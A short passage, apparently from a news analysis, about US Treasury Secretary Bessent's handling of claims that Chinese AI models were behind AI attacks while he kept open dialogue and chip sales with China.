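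Even when the evidence points abroad, a leader who wants an agreement with the rival may not use it. Bessent faced this conflict in November. On 10 November, a week before he left for the Shenzhen summit, he told an audience in New York that the US and China needed a dialogue on AI to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In the CNBC interview where he blamed Chinese models for every AI attack, he also said that Washington didn't want to break ties with Beijing, and he ruled out changing the policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. He blamed the models without accusing the Chinese government, so Americans heard that the danger came from China, but Trump had no formal accusation to follow up.
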